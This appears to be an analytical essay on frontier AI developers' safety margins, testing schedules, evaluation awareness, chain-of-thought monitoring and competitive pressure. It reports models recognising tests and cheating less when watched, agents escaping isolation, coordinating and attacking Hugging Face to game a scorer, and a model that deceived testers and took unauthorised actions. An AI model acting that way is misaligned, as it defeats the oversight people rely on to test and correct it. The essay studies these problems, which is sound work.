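To calculate the safety margin, we need to measure what a developer can handle safely and what its best model can do on the same scale. METR's measure of task length is a convenient one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

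Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and the developer can test and safeguard models with horizons of up to 64 hours. The margin is then two doublings. If the model's horizon doubles c times a year, and safety work raises the developer's limit by s doublings a year, a margin of M doublings lasts

M / (c − s) years

| | c | s | Margin runs out after | Model's horizon at that point |
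|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 2 | 2 years | 1,024 hours |
| Capability twice as fast | 6 | 2 | 6 months | 128 hours |
| Capability twice as fast, safety work 1.5 times as fast | 6 | 3 | 8 months | 256 hours |
| Both twice as fast | 6 | 4 | 1 year | 1,024 hours |

If capability grows twice as fast and safety work doesn't speed up, the margin runs out in a quarter of the time, because the difference between their rates rises from one doubling a year to four. If safety work also doubles its pace, the margin lasts half as long as in the starting case but runs out at the same level of capability. Faster scaling therefore reduces the margin at a given level of capability only if safety work doesn't speed up in proportion.

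Nobody can reliably estimate s. Testing, understanding and safeguards may also advance at different rates, in which case the slowest determines the margin.

### How often to test

Under the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, Anthropic would test for dangerous new capabilities after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. Under the second version, from October 2024, the company would "routinely" check whether effective compute had grown more than fourfold or six months had passed since the last full assessment. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary that quotes the original rule, objects that "routinely" sets no deadline for the check.

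If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, as in the earlier example, it quadruples in about five months (ln 4 / ln 30 = 0.41 years). Doubling the pace on a logarithmic scale squares the annual growth to 900-fold, so effective compute quadruples in about two and a half months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in an example where doubled progress turns ninefold growth into 81-fold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. On these figures, that would raise the number of tests the fourfold rule required from two or three a year to about five, making it stricter than the three-month rule, which already required four.

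The version in force since July 2026 relies more on a schedule, with Anthropic publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In six months, effective compute grows 5.5-fold at the slower pace and 30-fold at the faster one.

Two other rules partly make up for this. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Effective compute grows only 1.3-fold in 30 days at the slower pace and 1.7-fold at the faster one, so the 30-day limit is tighter than the old fourfold rule. But the 30 days start only once the company has recognised the greater risk.

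In its share prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that it has sometimes recognized a significant acceleration only after the fact, and that this may happen again. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What a testing period costs

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and try out different software tools for it on a small set of tasks. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs could finish in a day, but in practice the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

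Meanwhile, other models improve. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon on its original tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With a larger set of tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The table shows how far the frontier moves during a fixed period.

| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days | Twice as fast again |
|---|---|---|---|
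| 2 weeks | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 60 days | 22% | 37% | 89% |
| 90 days | 34% | 61% | 159% |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic now waits two weeks before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A single two-week evaluation uses up little of the margin, even at the fastest pace in the table. Delays are longer when testers have a queue. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, and a team that tested them one at a time, for two weeks each, would have needed eight weeks. METR doesn't promise to cover every release. When it updated its measurements in May 2026, it had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

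Tests also become too easy to measure the newest models precisely. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

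Harder test tasks take longer to make because someone has to find out how long a person needs to complete them. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. If the frontier horizon started at 16 hours and kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach 110 hours a year later, when one human attempt at a task of that length would take almost three working weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. Making new tests is therefore a more serious constraint than running the existing ones.

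### Abilities nobody tests for

Testers also have to know what to look for. Pachocki expects unknown abilities at a pretraining loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and he writes in OpenAI's essay that "we may not be testing for them today".

Even an ability a company is watching for can arrive abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve one after another. If the next such ability appears in a field nobody is testing, the developer may learn of it only after many people are using the model.

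An unexpected ability in a new AI model can quickly create work for many organisations besides its developer. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The developers found the problem before releasing the models, but organisations still have to install the replacement across a vast number of systems.

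If new abilities depend on the level of loss, faster progress makes more of them appear within one round of testing and leaves less time to respond to each one before the next appears, though it doesn't necessarily produce more of them in total.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. A model that recognises a test may or may not say so in its written reasoning.

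Anthropic examines activity inside a model to detect whether it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic can also suppress the activity associated with this awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. According to akulakov's summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, internally represented that it was in a test in about 29% of test sessions without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed that activity, the model cooperated more with misuse and deceived slightly more often, though the effects were small but consistent.

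Later models appear to act on their awareness more often. Anthropic has an AI investigator examine the internal activity behind each transcript from its automated behavioural audit, in which simulated situations tempt a model to misbehave. Another model then scores how strongly awareness of the test shaped what the audited model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts in which awareness influenced a substantive choice:

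- Claude Opus 5: 32%
- Claude Mythos 5.1: 35%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 36%
- Claude Mythos 5.2: 43%

These shares do not show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for publishing little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour, although the model's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use.

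In a small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a much larger effect. Two Claude models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
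| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If real use resembles the version without the line, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises would understate its cheating about fivefold. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The release of one new model had outdated a conclusion peralice published only four days earlier, that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test.

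### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers also monitor models by reading their chain of thought, which works best when a model has to write down its plans to carry them out. In September 2026, Pachocki said this method is becoming less useful because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and because better pretraining lets them do more without writing it out (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

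Anthropic's Kaplan acknowledges the same trend, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. He says stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked.

OpenAI is trying to monitor the model's internal activity along with its written reasoning. Until a replacement is reliable, each improvement in pretraining may weaken the monitoring a developer already has. The margin can therefore shrink because monitoring gets worse as well as because capabilities grow, and s in the formula can be negative for a while.

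### Use inside the company

Outside testing often focuses on public release, but a company can use a model long before then. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while only selected customers had access. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that during METR's investigation in autumn 2026, Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen.

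Models can pose risks before they are released. According to Anthropic's policy, models used extensively inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. They can also cause harm outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation and caused the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face.

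Rodriguez points out that if each model helps build the next one sooner, the time for checking it keeps shrinking. Suppose a thorough check takes one month, and the intervals between models are six months, then three, then one and a half. The check takes up 17% of the first interval, 33% of the second and 67% of the third. If the next interval is only three weeks, the new model is finished before the check on the previous one. The developer then has to leave its best model idle or let it work unchecked, and leaving it idle means losing ground to any close rival.

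More outside access could shorten the delay. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, although Mowshowitz thinks METR didn't get to run many tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could start before a model is finished, though they would still need tests that the model can't max out or recognise as tests.

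### Defences outside the companies

Governments, schools, hospitals and software suppliers adapt more slowly than AI companies release models. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published the first International AI Safety Report, an assessment for policymakers, in January 2025 and had to issue an update by October. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

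If models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) doubled every 131 days, they would grow 48-fold during a two-year project to replace insecure software. The project may still be worth doing, since better cryptography protects against strong and weak attackers alike. Other defences, such as a school's rules on homework or a bank's method of detecting fake voices, suit a particular level of AI capability and can be obsolete by the time they are ready.

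### How capability can help safety

Better models may also be safer. In Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, larger pretrained models scored lower for misaligned behaviour on the automated audit, which uses a scale of 1 to 10 where lower is better. The misalignment scores below are from IT之家's report on Kaplan's December post, and the awareness figures are from cheema.

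| Model | Misalignment score | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 | 43% (for Mythos 5.2) |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so the best score in the table belongs to a model whose awareness of the test affected its choices unusually often. Kaplan warns that this awareness complicates the trend.

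A model's safety score could improve just because it recognises more of its tests. Suppose two models both misbehave in 30% of the situations they take to be real and in 10% of those they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 32% of its tests, it misbehaves in 23.6% of them. If the second recognises 43%, it misbehaves in only 21.4%, although it is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

Still, some of the improvement is probably real, though awareness of being tested may exaggerate it. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2's cheating rate without the line about a benchmark was 34%, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1. With the line, the gap was much wider, at 7% compared with 53%.

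Larger or more capable models don't always score better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did better on the audit than Mythos 5, and later that misaligned behaviour was slightly worse in Mythos 5.1. Differences in post-training could explain these exceptions, and might also explain part of the trend with size.

A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often, because it can do more damage each time and people trust it with more important work. If the rate of misbehaviour halves while the average damage triples, the expected harm rises by half. Anthropic's risk ratings have risen. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating was "low" by the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Mowshowitz.

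Capable models can also do safety research. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher that can work on alignment, and Pachocki expects stronger models to help find software vulnerabilities and detect rogue agents. Kaplan thinks developers can strengthen independent monitoring models as the models being monitored improve, and use them to catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a restricted environment or tampering with a test. This help raises s in the formula, but Pachocki thinks it probably won't raise it enough to keep pace with pretraining.

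Better methods can also make testing more efficient. Anthropic has used small tests to forecast rare behaviour at much larger scale. For instance, it used 900 queries to predict the risk that a model would give dangerous information at least once in 90,000 queries. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts could save testers a lot of work on a known danger, but someone must first decide which behaviour to look for.

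Some safety problems can be studied only on capable models. For example, researchers could not have measured how Fable 5.2 changes its behaviour in tests by studying a model that doesn't recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic's policy gives a related reason not to pause alone: a responsible developer that stopped while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research.

This is a good reason to have access to a frontier model, but a weaker reason to build the next one quickly. Researchers could spend another six months studying a model that already recognises tests. Moving on sooner helps safety research only if they have learned most of what they can from the current model, or if the next one would be a much better assistant.

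### Speed and capability as separate causes

A model that recognises tests or hides its reasoning is a problem whether its developer took one year or four to build it, and so is the damage a criminal could do with it. Faster scaling, however, lengthens queues for evaluation, leaves less time to write harder tests and build defences that take years, and makes it more likely that models will help build their successors before anyone has finished checking them. Unforeseen abilities appear as models become more capable, and the pace of scaling determines how long people have to find them and prepare.

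Suppose a developer goes from a model with a 16-hour horizon to one with a 256-hour horizon, which is four doublings. This takes 16 months at three doublings a year and eight months at six. If safety work advances by two doublings a year in both cases, the margin shrinks by 1.3 doublings on the slower path and 2.7 on the faster one. But if researchers can't make progress on tests that a model can't recognise, that part of the margin shrinks by the full four doublings at either pace, and going slower only delays the loss by eight months.

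## Have developers cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

Developers are in a race to the bottom only if they do less safety work than they otherwise would and fear of rivals is the reason. A shrinking safety margin is not enough by itself. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 meet one of the two conditions, but hardly any clearly meet both.

| Case | Did safety work or safety rules weaken? | Was competition the reason? |
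|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens testing (reported April 2025) | Probably | Plausible, but not shown |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a safety report (April 2025) | Yes, for that release | Not shown |
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals' releases (April 2025) | The rule did | Yes, by its wording |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | The rule did | Yes, by the company's own account |
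| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | Monitoring had gaps, but they may not have been new | Not shown |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No | Competition did not prevent the cancellation |

### Testing time

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving them only days with new models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into the tests, which had become less thorough. A current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

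OpenAI disputed the story that it had reduced testing. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing weren't "very fair". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days after the story, offers a partial explanation. The company was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts still did slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

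More frequent releases can make a cut in testing look larger than it is. Suppose a company used to release one big model a year after 26 weeks of tests, and now releases eight smaller updates a year after a week of tests each. Testing time falls by 96% per release but by 69% per year. Automation might make up for some of that 69%. But it would not explain why people close to the tests found them less thorough, so OpenAI probably did reduce its safety work.

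Competition's role is less clear. City AM and Investing.com link the change to OpenAI's race with its rivals, and the timing fits. But a company that can build models faster has reason to release them faster even without rivals. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave staff this kind of explanation in a July 2026 memo, writing that the company was training models at a much faster cadence and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, quotes the memo, in which Chen also said that the demands on safety kept increasing.

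The memo announced that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The organisation chart alone doesn't show whether the merger brought safety staff into a model's development earlier or made it harder for them to object to a launch.

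Sometimes developers publish no account of their tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, as Obsolete noted, although the company advertised significant improvements over GPT-4o. That same week, OpenAI promised in its updated framework to publish findings "with each frontier model release", but this wording lets the company decide which of its models are frontier models.

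Developers can also end up replacing tests with weaker evidence without trying to save time. In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had already maxed out most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic could have invested earlier in harder tests, but a company with no rivals would also have faced a shortage of good ones.

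### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

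The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another. But the conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose its model blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 70 and still be more protective than the rival, although 30 requests in 100 would succeed instead of one. It could argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since anyone it refused could go to the rival. If the rival then fixed or withdrew its model, OpenAI's would be the least protected one left, and the announcement contains no rule for tightening the safeguards again.

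The clause shows that OpenAI was prepared to let a rival's conduct affect its safeguards, but not that it has done so. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it makes one. The same update removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. That narrows the framework, but the stated reasons concern which risks it should cover, not rivals.

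In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It had made that commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

| | First version, from September 2023 | Third version, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
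| What happens if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic doesn't halt a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one |
| Whether rivals' conduct matters | No | Anthropic commits to its recommendations for the whole industry only if it is confident that relevant rivals follow them too |
| How the policy sets safeguards | A fixed safety level for each level of capability | A case-by-case argument that the risk is low |

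Anthropic's revision of its safety pledge is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety rule and naming competition as a reason. The revised pledge includes an exception for comparable models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

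Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for it because he thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses his view and whether Anthropic broke its promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the old policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did, so the exception was new rather than a clarification of the old policy.

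Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. Suppose the company has 40% of users, and its rivals' models carry twice as much risk per user. If all its users switch to those rivals during a pause, total risk rises by a quarter (from 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 to 2.0). This assumes that the company's next model would be safer than its rivals' models. If that model lacks the safeguards it needs, it may be no safer, in which case going ahead with it would not keep total risk down.

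A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would let rivals gain ground, and a frontier developer nearly always has rivals close behind. The exception therefore removes the promise in many of the cases where people wanted it. The promise still holds when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is also when its models are most likely to create risks that no rival has created yet.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also promises less in some cases than it considers necessary. The company expects to meet its own recommendations for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help experts develop new ones, it recommends safeguards that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to overcome. That would probably mean security at about level 4 on the five-level scale that RAND, a research organisation, devised for protecting models from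 theft. But for these models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use.

It is harder to show that Anthropic did less safety work as a result. The company says it has not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others carried on with weak safeguards. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to stop alone. The new policy also added public goals for safety research and regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts review. However, the goals are explicitly not hard commitments, and the rules change often. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in its first 20 months and five between February and July 2026.

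The chief executive of Google DeepMind has expressed a similar concern, suggesting that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. This is evidence that industry leaders share the belief, but not that Google DeepMind weakened a rule or did less testing because of it.

### How much compute goes to safety

A company can change its published principles for show more easily than it can change how it uses its chips. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the part of that research and development that AI carries out, Business Today reported. Anthropic calls both figures conservative estimates and says some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on chips.

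A single week can't show a cut. Even a series of such weeks could mislead, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If the share for safety had fallen from 12% to 6% over a year, safety compute would still have doubled. Whether that was enough would depend on how much more there was to test. A useful record would include both the share and the amount over several years, with the same definition of safety work.

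Anthropic published the figures alongside an index of how much of its research AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries its own risk.

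In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked roughly 21,000 of the billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. If the number of agents keeps growing, Anthropic will need more reviewers or better automated monitors to maintain the same level of supervision.

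Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. Google DeepMind's count of the code changes that staff hand over to an agent covers programming rather than research as a whole. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who had led the team, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The reported shortfall is better evidence of underinvestment than Anthropic's 6%, because it can be compared with a promise. Leike's complaint about products suggests commercial pressure, but doesn't show whether that pressure came from rivals or customers.

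### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of focusing more on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His sincerity is hard to doubt because he gave up shares in Anthropic. He left two months before they would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the outlet, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

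Coxon's charge is about the companies' priorities, and it is better evidence of what drives them than of whether any of them skipped a particular test. Samuel Marks, replying from inside Anthropic, did not dispute the pressure. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, also acknowledged it that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, though he maintains that Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of speed.

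In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He resigned in autumn 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

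Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get worse as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which have several layers of protection to prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

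OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI didn't directly address the charge about sprints, but it had cancelled a release days earlier.

Robinson gives stronger evidence that OpenAI was hurrying than that rivals made it hurry. He blames a culture of extreme confidence among people who have succeeded by being confident, and a company with no rivals could have the same culture. But he thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies, which suggests he doesn't expect the market to supply them.

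By Fortune's count (2026), Coxon's departure was at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at frontier companies since 2023. The number is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many employees are satisfied with their company's safety work. The critics' accounts are more informative, because several people who held senior safety jobs at different companies described the same pressure to launch.

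### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It had tried to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages anyway, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

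The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised that this was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several failures in the company's safety work. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed within days. OpenAI already used programs to monitor models' written reasoning on many training runs, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring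 would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Haste could explain some of this. The tests restarted before anyone had understood the earlier warning, and according to Chen's memo that month, the company was training models much faster than before. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which models of this capability use tools. It says its overall response has come at significant cost and delayed its research, so working without such precautions presumably saved time and money.

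None of this shows that anyone left out a precaution to save time. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended on it. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards partly to see what the models could do, which is a normal aim of such tests. Poor communication between teams would also explain why the warning in May went no further.

METR's investigation can't answer this question, because its terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected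 some of its drafting decisions.

Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, and Amodei says that less severe ones have happened at Anthropic. According to Webull, Anthropic has also disclosed that it once used models without the required safeguards against biological risks. It fixed the problem and found no sign of misuse. If companies with different release schedules have the same kind of failure, the capability of the models is probably an important cause, although they are all in the same race.

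### Models that companies held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave testers inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also took unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

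OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, and shortly before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The timing makes this good evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because if pressure from rivals always overrode safety tests, we would expect OpenAI to have released the model.

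However, OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so a purely commercial company might have made the same decision. OpenAI was also under legal pressure. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI also lost less by cancelling the release than it might seem, since it kept the base model for later versions and released a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

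A model that customers love but that endangers people who never use it would be a harder test. In April, Anthropic gave only selected customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which comes closer to this test, though the company still earned money from them and used the model heavily itself.

OpenAI's restrictions on its own training are less ambiguous evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. These steps slowed work that its future position depends on, while its rivals carried on. Because they came after a serious public failure, they are better evidence that a company can slow down in a race than that it will do so in time.

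### Practices that spread, and outside scorecards

Safety practices can spread between competitors as well as erode. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones and would eventually inform laws. It now says this has partly happened. GovAI says developers' safety frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Such laws may be the most durable result of the race to the top, because a company no longer loses ground by following a practice once it is law.

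Looser rules may spread in the same way. OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional on rivals' behaviour in April 2025, and Anthropic did so ten months later. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied the idea, but each company that adds such a condition makes it easier for the next to add one.

Outside testing has also become more common. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic also aimed to become at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but the work did add to its testing.

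The best-known independent scorecard is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of independent experts grades each company's safety practices. The panel also considers what companies choose to report about their practices and policies in the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), so companies that answer fully may look better than companies that do the same work but disclose less.

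The institute is independent of the developers, but it is not neutral about the race. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself. A separate panel of experts does the grading, which limits the effect of the institute's own views. Each grade describes a company's practices at one time, so the panel would have to ask the same questions year after year to detect a cut. To link a cut to competition, it would also need to know what the company had planned before its rival's latest release.

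## Would slowing down help, and what would a limit measure?

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. No leading developer stopped, and four months later Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

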